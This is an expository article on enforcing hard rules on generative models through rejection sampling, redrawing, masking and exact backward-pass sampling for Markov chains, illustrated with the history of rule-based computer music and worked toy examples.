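# Imposing hard rules on a generative model at sampling time: filters, resampling and their cost in diversity

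## What a rule filter does to a model's distribution

A generative model of text or music produces new sequences that resemble the ones it was trained on. Fioretto (2026), in *Course Overview and Taxonomy of Constraints*, separates plausibility, meaning that an output looks like the training data, from validity, meaning that it meets an explicit requirement. For example, a bridge design can look like every other bridge and still exceed its stress limits. A rule filter enforces validity without retraining the model. It checks what the model produces against a written rule and releases only what passes. Composers used such filters on random notes in the 1950s, and programmers now use them to get well-formed code and data from language models. Besides removing errors, a filter usually changes how often each remaining output appears, and the size of that change depends on how the filter works.

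### Sequences and their probabilities

Most of these models work from left to right. A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*). In a music model, a token may be a note. At each step the model takes the sequence so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the sequence. Such models are called autoregressive because each draw becomes part of the input to the next.

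The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, a survey of the field, write it as

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". A toy model that writes two-note melodies from C and G is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it opens on C or G with probability 0.5 each. After C it writes C with probability 0.2 and G with 0.8; after G it writes C with 0.6 and G with 0.4. The four possible melodies then have these probabilities: CC 0.10, CG 0.40, GC 0.30, GG 0.20. A real model differs in having far too many sequences to list. In what follows, the base model is the trained model before anyone imposes a rule, and p is its distribution over complete sequences.

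### Rules and preferences

A hard constraint, or rule, is a yes-or-no test that every released output must pass. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of permitted sequences. For example, a melody may have to end on the tonic, the home note of its key, or a reply may have to be valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. If one closing brace is missing from the JSON, the receiving program cannot read any of it. The melody test checks only the last note, while the JSON test has to keep track of every bracket and quotation mark from the first character on.

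Toxicity scores, reward models and style ratings express degrees of preference by assigning a number to each output, which a sampler can use to make good outputs more common. In Fioretto's formulation, a preference multiplies p(x) by exp(−λφ(x)), where φ is a penalty and λ sets its strength, while a rule multiplies p(x) by 1 or 0. An output with a finite penalty therefore stays possible, however large the penalty is.

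A threshold turns any score into a rule. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, accepted a short story only if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98. Such a filter guarantees only the classifier's score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the test misjudges what people want, the filter will still release bad outputs.

### The exact conditional distribution

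Passing the rule is not much to ask by itself. A program that printed the same valid JSON object every time would satisfy it perfectly. The further demand is that the filter should disturb the base model as little as possible, and the obvious candidate is to strike out the forbidden sequences and rescale the rest so that their probabilities again sum to 1:

g(x) = p(x) / Z if x passes the rule, and 0 otherwise.

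Here Z, the acceptance rate, is the sum of p(x) over all permitted sequences, which is the probability that a single unfiltered sample passes. The distribution g is the exact conditional distribution of p given that the sequence is permitted. If the toy melodies must end on C, the permitted ones are CC and GC, Z is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, and g assigns 0.25 to CC and 0.75 to GC. GC remains three times as likely as CC.

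The main attraction of g is that it preserves these ratios, and so keeps whatever the model has learned about the relative merits of permitted outputs. Kim and colleagues give the example of a base model that makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as likely as the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences pass the rule, the first remains exactly 100 times as likely under g.

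There is also a precise sense in which no valid distribution lies closer to the base model. The usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For distributions q and p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Let q be any distribution that produces only permitted sequences. On those sequences p(x) = Z · g(x), so

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / (Z · g(x)) ) = KL(q‖g) − log Z.

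The term −log Z is the same for every q. The other term is never negative and is zero only when q = g. So g is the unique closest valid distribution to the base model, at distance −log Z. Kim and colleagues prove this in much the same way. For the toy rule, the distance is −log₂ 0.40, or about 1.32 bits. A sampler that produced CC and GC equally often would also obey the rule, but its distance from the base model would be 1.53 bits.

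KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that the divergence from a sampler to g can be infinite if the sampler has any chance of producing an output that breaks the rule. By that measure, a method that follows the rule 99.9% of the time is no nearer to g than one that follows it half the time, so researchers usually compare faithfulness using only the outputs that pass.

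Sampling from g can be hard even with a formula for it. The base model supplies next-token probabilities for p, but the probability of a first token under g also depends on how often sequences that start with it satisfy the rule. In the toy case, one can calculate that the melody should open on C a quarter of the time instead of half, because melodies that open on C seldom return to it. Long sequences have too many possible continuations to sum over, and Kim and colleagues proved that no general shortcut exists if P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. Their proof uses a base model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that checks the solution. Only solvable puzzles can appear under g, so a fast autoregressive model that matched g exactly would give unsolvable puzzles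 zero probability. Anyone could then quickly find out whether a puzzle had a solution by computing its probability, which would contradict the conjecture. The theorem concerns the worst case, and some rules are trivial. If a rule fixes the opening words, for example, the program can start from them.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a very simple way to draw from g. It generates a complete output from the base model, tests it, and starts over from scratch if it fails, repeating until an output passes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acceptance rejection method* credits the general technique to John von Neumann, whose *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, included in his collected works of 1961, dealt with supplying random numbers to fast computers. The general technique accepts a candidate with a probability that depends on the ratio between two densities,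 which is always 1 or 0 when the rule is yes-or-no.

The procedure samples exactly from g. For x to be the output accepted on draw k, the first k − 1 draws must fail and the next must be x, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ · p(x). Summing over every k gives p(x)/Z, which is g(x). The argument holds only if the program discards the whole output after each failure. Someone who kept the opening note of the toy melody and redrew only the last one until it came up C would get CC and GC equally often. Redrawing single notes, as the early music programs did, and masking forbidden tokens at each step both cause this kind of distortion.

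Exactness requires more computation. If each draw passes with probability Z, an accepted output takes 1/Z draws on average, or 100 draws at an acceptance rate of 1%. At that rate, about 37% of runs will still have no accepted output after 100 draws, and 5% will have none after nearly 300. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee on how many samples the program must reject before it accepts one.

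The distance between the base model and the rule is −log₂ Z bits, so the expected number of draws is 2 raised to that distance, and each additional bit doubles the expected number. Lipkin and colleagues state this exponential relation for the choice of a single token, and the same algebra applies to whole outputs.

Measured acceptance rates vary widely. Kim and colleagues asked Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, for 30-token texts containing the string "amazing". About 0.23% of samples qualified, or one in 435, which puts g nearly 9 bits away from the base model. When they required stories to have a happy last sentence, one draw in 200 passed. In Parys and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed about two draws per question to write a grammatical database query, and about eight for each molecule of a specified chemical class. On a task that required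 XML files with a particular kind of header, plain rejection sampling produced fewer than 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts.

Longer outputs are less likely to pass the filter. On one program-writing task, Parys and colleagues found that the model repeatedly placed 2% to 8% of its probability on continuations that broke the grammar. If a model had an independent 2% chance of breaking the rule at each of 100 tokens, about one output in eight would pass. At 8%, roughly one in 4,200 would. Z therefore depends on both the model and the rule, and a rule that one model almost always satisfies can reject nearly everything another produces.

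### Measuring diversity

A filter that always returned the same few valid outputs would be useless for most purposes, so studies of filtering usually report some measure of diversity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that quantify diversity and found over 100 names for such measures. It sorts many of the measures using a scheme from the policy scholar Andy Stirling, which distinguishes variety (how many kinds of thing a collection contains), balance (how evenly the items spread across the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another).

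Entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average unpredictability of a draw in bits. It combines variety and balance, and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The toy model has an entropy of 1.85 bits over its four melodies, while g, the distribution under the rule, has 0.81 bits.

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct outputs. For text, people often count short word sequences instead. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-token sequences by the length of the sample, though Estève and colleagues note that papers disagree about which length to use. Counting strings treats a paraphrase as new, so in *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to group answers that a user would find interchangeable, and counted the groups. Ten answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell into fewer than three groups on average. The classifier agreed with human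 labels 79% of the time, so the count is fairly noisy.

Coverage is the share of the possible valid answers that a set of samples includes. It is easy to calculate for a question like "name a country in North America", where someone can list all the answers. For open-ended requests, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a quality-weighted version, which divides the total quality score of the distinct answers by the best total that the same number of answers could achieve. In software testing, coverage is the number of lines of a program that a set of generated test files causes to run.

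Pairwise distance measures disparity by averaging how different two outputs are, over every pair or a random selection of pairs. Self-BLEU, a common variant, scores the overlap in word sequences between each output and the others, so a lower score means more diversity. Another variant compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent meaning. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which variety, balance or disparity was varied one at a time. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, on all three.

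These measures can give conflicting results for the same texts. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares samples from a language model with those from the ninth generation of a self-training process. The logarithm of the number of distinct items fell by 0.81 bits, while a form of entropy that gives more weight to common items rose by 0.94 bits. Distinct-2 and self-BLEU barely changed. A claim that a filter "preserves diversity" therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

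The effect of a filtering method should be measured against g, not against the unfiltered model. In the toy example, the rule itself lowers the entropy from 1.85 to 0.81 bits, and no sampler faithful to g could avoid that. Only the further difference between a method's outputs and g is due to the method. That difference can raise entropy as well as lower it. The unfaithful sampler that splits CC and GC evenly, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit, higher than that of g. A rule can also raise entropy if it forbids the one answer that a model nearly always gives.

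### Validity, faithfulness and computation

Every method for imposing a rule trades among three quantities: validity (whether all outputs pass), faithfulness (how close the distribution of outputs is to g), and computation (how much generation each accepted output takes). Kim and colleagues use these three criteria. The base model alone needs little computation but breaks the rule. Rejection sampling is perfect on validity and faithfulness, but the computation it needs has no upper limit. Filtering at each step can enforce the rule with little computation, but it reduces faithfulness.

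Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because a direct comparison needs samples from g, and sampling from g takes a lot of computation in precisely the cases of interest. For the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts from the base model and kept about 2,300 as a reference. Parys and colleagues used 100 samples per method and a rough estimate of KL divergence that stays above zero even when the method is exact.

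The same "amazing" experiment shows how easily faithfulness can decline while the other two improve. Kim and colleagues added a prompt that told the model to use the word, then discarded the failures as before. Every released text contained "amazing", and they discarded far fewer draws. But self-BLEU on two-token sequences rose from 0.315 under g to 0.438, and average similarity between texts rose from 0.365 to 0.488. The word was spread fairly evenly through the text under g, but with the prompt it was concentrated towards the beginning.

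## Screening random notes by rules, 1955 to 2010

Redrawing single notes goes back to some of the earliest computer music. In September 1955 Lejaren Hiller, who had studied both chemistry and composition, and the mathematician Leonard Isaacson began programming the Illiac, a computer at the University of Illinois, to write music. By November 1956 they had finished the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet in four movements. In *Experimental Music* (1959), Hiller and Isaacson trace their technique to earlier work on polymers, long-chain molecules such as rubber. They had modelled a polymer as a random walk that may never return to a point it has already visited. AMSER, an online library of teaching material, describes a program similar to one Hiller and two colleagues wrote in 1954. The program described there starts random walks on a grid and discards each one as soon as it crosses itself.

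### From discarding to trying again

For the first music program, Hiller and Isaacson numbered two octaves of white piano notes from 0 to 14. Subtracting one note's number from another's gives the interval between them, so a rule of composition becomes arithmetic. The Illiac could produce about a thousand random integers a second, according to the foreword to Hiller and Isaacson's score, *Illiac Suite for String Quartet*. The program tested each integer against the rules and stored it if it passed.

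An initial trial used four rules. A melody had to start and end on middle C, stay within an octave, and avoid leaps of a seventh or a tritone (three whole tones). As soon as a note broke a rule, the program discarded the whole melody and began again, which is a form of rejection sampling that stops at the first error. Attempts at longer melodies succeeded less often, and Hiller and Isaacson expected that more rules would soon make success very rare.

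Hiller and Isaacson replaced this "discard" method with a "try-again" method, which rejected only the offending note and drew another. According to their book, the program erased the composition and started a new one after fifty failures at the same point. According to the score's foreword, it erased only part of the composition. Both accounts can be true if "composition" in the book means the passage in progress, since the program wrote the early movements as separate settings of three to twelve notes. Hiller and Isaacson also considered testing the available notes in a fixed order, but objected that this would favour notes early in the list.

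The program for the second movement, more than 1,900 instructions long, wrote for four voices under sixteen rules of strict counterpoint, the textbook method of combining melodies. It built the music one chord at a time, drawing the cello's note first, then the viola's and the two violins'. Some rules applied to the whole chord, and breaking one could send the program back to the chord's first note. Hiller and Isaacson could switch rules off, and the movement opens with random white-key notes and adds rules until all of them apply.

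An earlier four-voice program had shown that rules could make music monotonous. Few notes passed all the tests, and repeating a note was an easy way to satisfy them, so the same note often recurred many times in one voice. Hiller and Isaacson added a rule allowing no more than one repeat in succession. They did not examine how much of the monotony came from the rules and how much from redrawing.

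### A pop song and 600 hymns

Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho used much the same method on a Datatron computer in California to write "Push-Button Bertha", a popular tune first broadcast in July 1956. They had looked for patterns in a hundred hit songs. Guerrieri recounts in *Automation Divine* that their six rules included a limit on leaps and a requirement that five successive notes in one direction be followed by a note in the other. According to a company pamphlet quoted in Ames's *Automated Composition in Retrospect* (1987), the operator keyed in a ten-digit number, from which the machine generated 1,000 digits. Each digit stood for one of ten notes. The program tested the notes in turn and kept only those that fitted the rules. Klein and Bolitho never disclosed the success rate and released only the one song.

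In both projects the notes were initially random, and any resemblance to an existing style came from the rules. Brooks, Hopkins and colleagues (1957), in *An Experiment in Musical Composition*, started instead from a model that had learned a style. They took 37 hymn tunes with the same metre, transposed them to C, and divided each into 64 eighth-note cells, each of which either struck a note or held the previous one. A computer at Harvard counted how often each note followed each short sequence of notes, then wrote new hymns by drawing from those frequencies. Such a model, in which the next note depends only on a fixed number of preceding notes, is called a Markov chain. The program ignored the preceding notes at what Brooks and colleagues called order one, and took account of seven at order eight.

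The rules dealt with rhythm and endings. For example, each bar had to begin with a struck note, and the hymn had to end on a long C. If a note broke a rule, the program drew another, and after 15 failures it abandoned the hymn. But if it could not reach the final C in 15 tries, it reused the first 57 notes to begin another attempt.

The team completed over 600 hymns from about 6,000 starts, so about nine attempts in ten failed. The base model's own acceptance rate must have been much lower, because redrawing and reusing openings raised the success rate. With a plain quarter-note rhythm, the success rate fell from 100% at order one to 2.5% at order seven, then rose to 8.4% at order eight. The rise was a bad sign for diversity, since a few of the order-eight hymns were identical to hymns in the sample and several others joined the first half of one to the second half of another. Copies passed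 the rhythm test easily because the originals had the right rhythm.

Brooks and colleagues also encountered what later researchers call dead ends, partial outputs that have not yet broken a rule but cannot be completed without breaking one. With a looser rhythmic rule, some lower-order hymns strayed so far that they could not meet a later requirement.

### Why redrawing and masking are the same

Brooks and colleagues remark, without proof, that redrawing notes to fit the metre is equivalent to using a separate probability table for each point in the hymn. We can prove this by applying the earlier argument about rejection sampling to a single note. Suppose the model gives note a probability p(a) at some step, and let F be the feasible mass, the total probability of the notes the rules allow. Redrawing until a note passes is rejection sampling with acceptance rate F, so it keeps an allowed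 note a with probability p(a)/F.

A mask sets the probabilities of forbidden notes to zero and divides the others by their sum, F, so each allowed note a again has probability p(a)/F. Masking and redrawing therefore give the same distribution at that step and differ only in computation. Redrawing takes 1/F draws on average, while masking takes one draw but has to test every note in advance.

Hiller and Isaacson sometimes made this substitution by hand. One of their rules required a voice to repeat its note or move to a neighbouring one after a leap. For that next note, the program drew −1, 0 or +1 and added it to the previous note, instead of drawing from all fifteen notes and rejecting most of them.

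Limiting the number of tries doesn't change the proportions among the allowed notes, but it sometimes ends an attempt that could have continued. If only one of the Illiac's 15 notes fits, 50 draws will all miss it about 3% of the time. If the allowed notes have a combined probability of 10%, the hymn program's 15 draws would all fail about 21% of the time.

### Restart, redraw or step back

The proof covers a single step. Over a whole piece, the distribution depends on how much the program erases after a failure. Extending the two-note model from the previous section to three notes is enough to show the difference. After C, the model chooses G 80% of the time, and after G, it chooses C 60% of the time. The melody must again end on C. The table compares erasing the whole melody, only the last note, or the last two notes.

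| | Restart the melody | Redraw the last note | Step back and redraw the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 4.5% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| CGC | 54.5% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| GCC | 13.6% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| GGC | 27.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| KL divergence from the exact conditional distribution | 0 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Average notes drawn per melody | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Only restarting gives the exact conditional distribution. Redrawing the last note makes GCC more than twice as common as it should be. The model seldom writes C after C, so most melodies that reach GC should fail, but redrawing gives every one of them a valid ending. Stepping back two notes corrects the balance between the second and third notes but not the first note, so the melody still opens on C half the time instead of the correct 59%. In general, a program that returns to a fixed point draws the later notes from the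 right distribution given the earlier ones, but leaves the earlier notes at the wrong frequencies.

For redrawing at every step, the size of the error has a simple formula if there are no dead ends. Each step divides the probability of the chosen note by that step's feasible mass, so a finished piece x has probability

p(x) / (F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₙ).

Redrawing each rejected note favors pieces that pass through points where the model gave little total probability to the allowed notes. If the product of these totals over all the notes is the same for every valid piece, redrawing preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid pieces, but rules that depend on earlier notes rarely meet this condition.

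The hymn program, apart from its special procedure for endings, fell between restarting and pure redrawing. If a program allows K tries per note and then restarts the whole piece, the probability of a finished piece is proportional to

p(x) · ∏ₜ [1 − (1 − Fₜ)ᴷ] / Fₜ.

When K = 1, every factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to p(x), which is exact rejection sampling. As K grows, the factors approach 1/Fₜ, as they would with a mask. A low limit on tries therefore wastes more attempts but stays closer to the base model.

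Backtracking became a standard technique in rule-based composition. The best-known example is CHORAL, which Kemal Ebcioğlu developed in the 1980s to harmonise chorale melodies in the style of Bach. It used about 350 rules, ranked the candidates at each step by weighted musical preferences, and returned to an earlier step when none led to a solution. Ebcioğlu wanted one good harmonisation of a given melody, so it did not matter how often each alternative would appear in a large sample.

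### Noise and learned styles

Hiller and Isaacson knew that the try-again method gave some melodies more weight than others. They wrote that they did "not have to normalize for any unequal weighting", unlike in many simulations of physical systems. A chemist must count every permitted shape of a polymer correctly to get its average size right. In 1955 Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth published a method that built polymer chains by moving only to unoccupied points and corrected the bias by weighting each finished chain by the reciprocal of its probability.

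The bias in the music could be large. If the only rule is that every leap must be followed by a repeat or a step, the Illiac's fifteen notes allow 1,165 three-note melodies. Restarting after each failure would make them all equally likely, and 45% would open with a leap. Redrawing only the failed note raises that share to 81%, because the program fixes the second note before the rule applies. The entropy falls from 10.2 to 9.8 bits. When the base distribution is uniform noise, redrawing cannot raise entropy above that of the exact conditional distribution, which is already uniform over the permitted melodies.

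Even so, composers had little musical reason to correct the bias, because the uniform distribution was not based on any judgement about which melodies were better. A composer who disliked the result could add a rule, as Hiller and Isaacson did with the repeated notes.

The hymn model was different, since its probabilities were all it had learned about hymns. Brooks and colleagues maintained that reusing the first 57 notes did not affect how faithfully the hymns followed the probabilities of note combinations. That is correct for each individual draw, but not for finished hymns. Suppose the model could bring one opening to the required ending half the time, and another only 5% of the time. Restarting from scratch after each failure would make the first opening ten times as likely to be kept as the second. Retrying only the ending until it succeeds keeps both openings as often as the model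 produces them, so more of the finished hymns have an ending to which the model assigns a low probability after that opening.

Brooks and colleagues published success rates and sample hymns, but did not compare the finished hymns with the exact conditional distribution. The separate tables they described can be made exact for a Markov chain with rules of this kind if each note's probability also accounts for the chance of completing the piece. Researchers applied this calculation to music from 2011.

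## Exact sampling under rules for Markov chains, 2011 to 2026

A program can sample a Markov chain directly from the exact conditional distribution, without discarding any samples. A chain of order one chooses each note based only on the previous note, so the whole model fits in a table with one row of probabilities for each possible previous note. François Pachet's Continuator, introduced in 2002, used a Markov model to answer a musician's keyboard phrase with a new phrase in the same style. Players also wanted to control the answers, for example by making a fast run end on a particular note. A plain Markov chain cannot guarantee that, because it chooses each note without regard to what has to come later.

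In 2011, Pachet, Roy and Barbieri set out in *Finite-Length Markov Processes with Constraints* to build a new chain that would produce only melodies that obey a rule, each with its original probability divided by the acceptance rate Z. Most earlier systems had added search to the random draws, such as generate-and-test, in which the program keeps trying until a melody fits. Pachet and colleagues objected that search might never find a valid melody, was too slow for live performance, and produced melodies with the wrong probabilities. The last objection does not apply to rejection sampling. Random draws also ran into dead ends, because in a chain learned from a few phrases, some notes have no recorded continuation and others cannot lead to the required ending in the steps that remain.

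### A melody that must end on D

Pachet and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Markov chain that generates four-note melodies. They estimated its probabilities from counts in two short tunes made up of the notes C, D and E.

| Previous note | C next | D next | E next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first note) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

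The chain can generate 60 different melodies. If the last note must be D, 16 of them qualify, and their probabilities total Z = 77/384, or about 20%. Rejection sampling would therefore take about five attempts per melody. A program that redrew only the last note would sometimes get stuck, because the chain never produces two Ds in a row and the third note is D with probability 19/96.

The first part of the repair removes the dead ends using arc consistency, a technique from constraint programming for eliminating impossible values. The program lists the notes allowed at each position and crosses off any note that has no possible partner in a neighbouring list. Crossing off one note can leave another without a partner, so the program repeats the check until nothing changes. In the example, the fourth list contains only D, and D cannot follow D, so the program crosses D off the third list. The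 first two lists stay the same. For rules about single positions or pairs of neighbouring notes, Pachet and colleagues prove that any partial melody that respects the remaining lists and the allowed transitions can be completed, so the program never has to go back and change a note.

That guarantees valid sequences but not the right probabilities. With D removed from the third position, the row for a previous C contains 1/2 for C and 1/4 for E, which no longer add up to 1. Dividing each row by its sum gives 2/3 and 1/3 here, but it distorts the relative probabilities of whole sequences. This is the mask of the previous section, extended to exclude dead ends as well as forbidden notes. It gives CCCD probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 2/3 · 1 = 1/6 and CDCD probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/16. The original chain makes CCCD exactly twice as likely as CDCD, and the exact values are 12/77 and 6/77.

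| Melodies | Original chain | Each row rescaled separately | Exact conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCD | 1/32 | 1/6 | 12/77 |
| ECCD | 1/48 | 1/9 | 8/77 |
| CCED, CECD | 1/64 | 1/12 | 6/77 |
| CDCD, CDED | 1/64 | 1/16 | 6/77 |
| ECED, EECD, DCCD, DECD | 1/96 | 1/18 | 4/77 |
| EDCD, EDED | 1/96 | 1/24 | 4/77 |
| CEED | 1/128 | 1/24 | 3/77 |
| EEED, DCED, DEED | 1/192 | 1/36 | 2/77 |

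The error depends on the second note. After a C or an E, the chain gives a probability of one quarter to a D in third place, which is a dead end. Rescaling divides that quarter among the remaining notes without lowering the probability of the C or E that came before. After a D, the next note is always C or E, so there is no dead end to remove. As a result, melodies with D second are about 20% too rare, and all the others are about 7% too common. The KL divergence from the exact distribution is only 0.01 bits, so the error is small in this example.

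### Carrying the sums backward

To correct the probabilities, the program needs the future validity of each note at each position: the probability that the original chain, continuing from there, will produce a valid melody. Write vᵢ(a) for the future validity of note a at position i. At the last position it is 1 for an allowed note and 0 for a forbidden one. Every earlier value follows from the values one step later:

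vᵢ(a) = Σ_b p(b | a) · vᵢ₊₁(b),

where the sum runs over every possible next note b. If the rule forbids a at position i, vᵢ(a) is 0, and if it forbids the pair ab, that term drops out of the sum.

In the example, a C in third place has a future validity of 1/4, the probability that D comes next. A C in second place has a future validity of 3/16, the sum of 1/2 · 1/4 for continuing to C, 1/4 · 0 for D and 1/4 · 1/4 for E. Working back to the first note gives the following values.

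| Note | In first place | In second place | In third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 13/64 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| D | 12/64 | 1/4 | 0 |
| E | 13/64 | 3/16 | 1/4 |

One more sum, weighted by the probabilities of the first note, gives 1/2 · 13/64 + 1/6 · 12/64 + 1/3 · 13/64 = 77/384. This is the exact value of Z, which the program has computed without drawing any melodies.

The program then writes the melody from left to right, choosing b after a with probability

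p(b | a) · vᵢ₊₁(b) / vᵢ(a).

The program draws the first note a with probability p(a) · v₁(a) / Z, which is 39/77 for C, 12/77 for D and 26/77 for E. After an opening C, the second note is C with probability 6/13, D with 4/13 and E with 3/13. CCCD therefore has probability 39/77 · 6/13 · 2/3 · 1 = 12/77, which is the correct value. The same holds for every valid melody because each v appears once in the numerator, when the program draws the note, and once in the denominator, when it draws the next one, so they all cancel and leave p(x)/Z.

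Pachet and colleagues get the same numbers by normalising the last table row by row and using each row's sum to weight the table before it. The result is another Markov chain, whose table changes from one position to the next. The rule about the last note also changes the probabilities of the first. C opens 50.6% of the melodies instead of 50%, and D 15.6% instead of 16.7%.

The backward pass computes n values at each of L positions, and each value is a sum of n terms, so the pass takes O(L n²) time. A melody of 43 notes on 25 pitches would take about 27,000 multiplications, although there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible melodies. The program can reuse the result to sample any number of melodies, each in O(L n) time.

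This made the method fast enough to use in performance. Pachet and colleagues took less than a millisecond to generate a 43-note line over the chords of an improvisation by the jazz guitarist John McLaughlin, with its first, middle and last notes fixed to match his. They also used rules on single notes to shape a reply to a player's phrase. For example, a reply sounds like an answer if its last note must equal the first note of the phrase.

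They suggested skipping the backward pass when a wider choice of rules matters more than accurate probabilities. As a test, they required any three consecutive notes to be all different, which an order-one chain cannot express as a rule about neighbouring notes. Six melodies satisfy this requirement. The original chain makes CDEC twice as likely as CEDC, but separate rescaling gives each a probability of 1/4.

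### Rules that a finite automaton can check

Metre raised a similar difficulty. Rules about particular positions cannot express it, because a bar of music has a fixed total duration but a varying number of notes. Roy and Pachet (2013), in *Enforcing Meter in Finite-Length Markov Sequences*, found an efficient way to eliminate notes that could not lead to a metrically correct sequence. Their procedure did not specify how often each possible sequence should appear.

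Papadopoulos, Pachet and colleagues published a more general solution in 2015, in *Exact Sampling for Regular and Markov Constraints With Belief Propagation*. It covers every rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its present state and the symbol it reads, and it accepts the sequence if it ends in a state designated as accepting. For instance, if the rule is that a line of verse has 36 syllables, the state can be the number of syllables so far, with 36 as the only accepting state. If the rule is that three notes in a row must differ, the state has to record the last two notes.

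Papadopoulos and colleagues replace each note by a pair consisting of the note and the automaton's state after reading it. The next pair depends only on the present pair, so the pairs form a Markov chain. The original rule, whatever its range, becomes a rule about neighbouring pairs and the final state, so the backward pass works as before. Each valid melody follows exactly one path through the states, so the sums include it once and its probability is correct. For the rule about three different notes, this gives CDEC a probability of 1/3 and CEDC 1/6, restoring the ratio of two to one.

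They describe the calculation as belief propagation, an algorithm that Judea Pearl published in 1982 for combining probabilities across a network of linked variables. Each variable passes partial sums to its neighbours. The result is exact if the network has no loops, and here the network is a line. The amount of computation depends on the number of pairs, so the method is slow when the automaton has many states.

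Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the exactness of their belief propagation sampler by generating eight-word sequences from an order-one model of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, under a rule against copying. They compared it with a random walk that used the same automaton, and so also obeyed the rule, but chose each word by the model's ordinary probabilities. Over more than 20 million sequences, the walk produced many of them far too often or too seldom, while the frequencies from belief propagation closely matched the expected values. The team estimated those expected values by approximating Z as the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that either method had found. Belief propagation generated 3,500 sequences a second, compared with 5,500 for the walk and about 50 for an earlier program based on constraint solving.

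### A limit on copying

The rule in that experiment addresses a problem Brooks and colleagues met in 1957, when some of their order-eight hymns were copies. The order of a Markov chain limits how far back the model looks, but a passage of any length can still be copied word for word if each step happens to follow the source. In *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation*, Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet (2014) measured the longest copied passage in each of a few hundred sequences based on an English translation of *Eugene Onegin*. The median length was two words at orders one and two, nine at order three, 45 at order four and 78 at order five.

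Their remedy, MaxOrder, forbids every passage of a chosen length that occurs in the training text. With ABRACADABRA as the text and a length of four, it forbids seven strings, from ABRA to DABR. RADADACAB remains possible, since each of its letter pairs occurs in the text but none of its four-letter strings does. The automaton has to track how much of a forbidden string the latest letters match, and forbidden strings can overlap. If ABCD and BCEF are both forbidden, following ABC with E avoids the first string but matches three letters of the second. Papadopoulos and Roy adapted a 1975 string-matching algorithm by Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick to track these overlaps. The automaton's size grows only in proportion to the total length of the forbidden strings, and building one for the 32,719-word Pushkin text took about a fifth of a second.

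The rule can leave very few valid sequences. With a Markov chain of order three, only 29 sequences of 20 words avoided copying nine words in a row, and their combined probability was 10⁻²². Rejection sampling would need about 10²² attempts to find one of them, while sampling with the automaton produces them directly. But no sampler could produce more than those 29 sequences. With a limit of five words, no sequence satisfied the rule.

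The 2014 program chose among the surviving words using the chain's ordinary probabilities, which Papadopoulos and Roy recognised would not always give the right distribution. Combining the automaton with the backward pass corrected this. Papadopoulos, Pachet and Roy (2021) note in *Generating non-plagiaristic Markov sequences with max order Sampling* that the forbidden strings need not come from the training text and could include, for example, short phrases that repeat themselves. The 2014 paper gave the algorithm only as pseudocode. Aamir and Bodily (2022) implemented it, and their results confirmed that it prevents verbatim copying. A tune moved into another key still passes unless the list includes its transpositions.

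### Repeating a passage

Most music repeats itself, and a composer may want the ninth chord to equal the first without specifying which chord. A finite automaton can check this by keeping track of the first chord until it reaches the ninth. With 56 possible chords, it must distinguish 56 cases. If four such comparisons are pending at once, it must distinguish 56⁴ cases, or nearly ten million.

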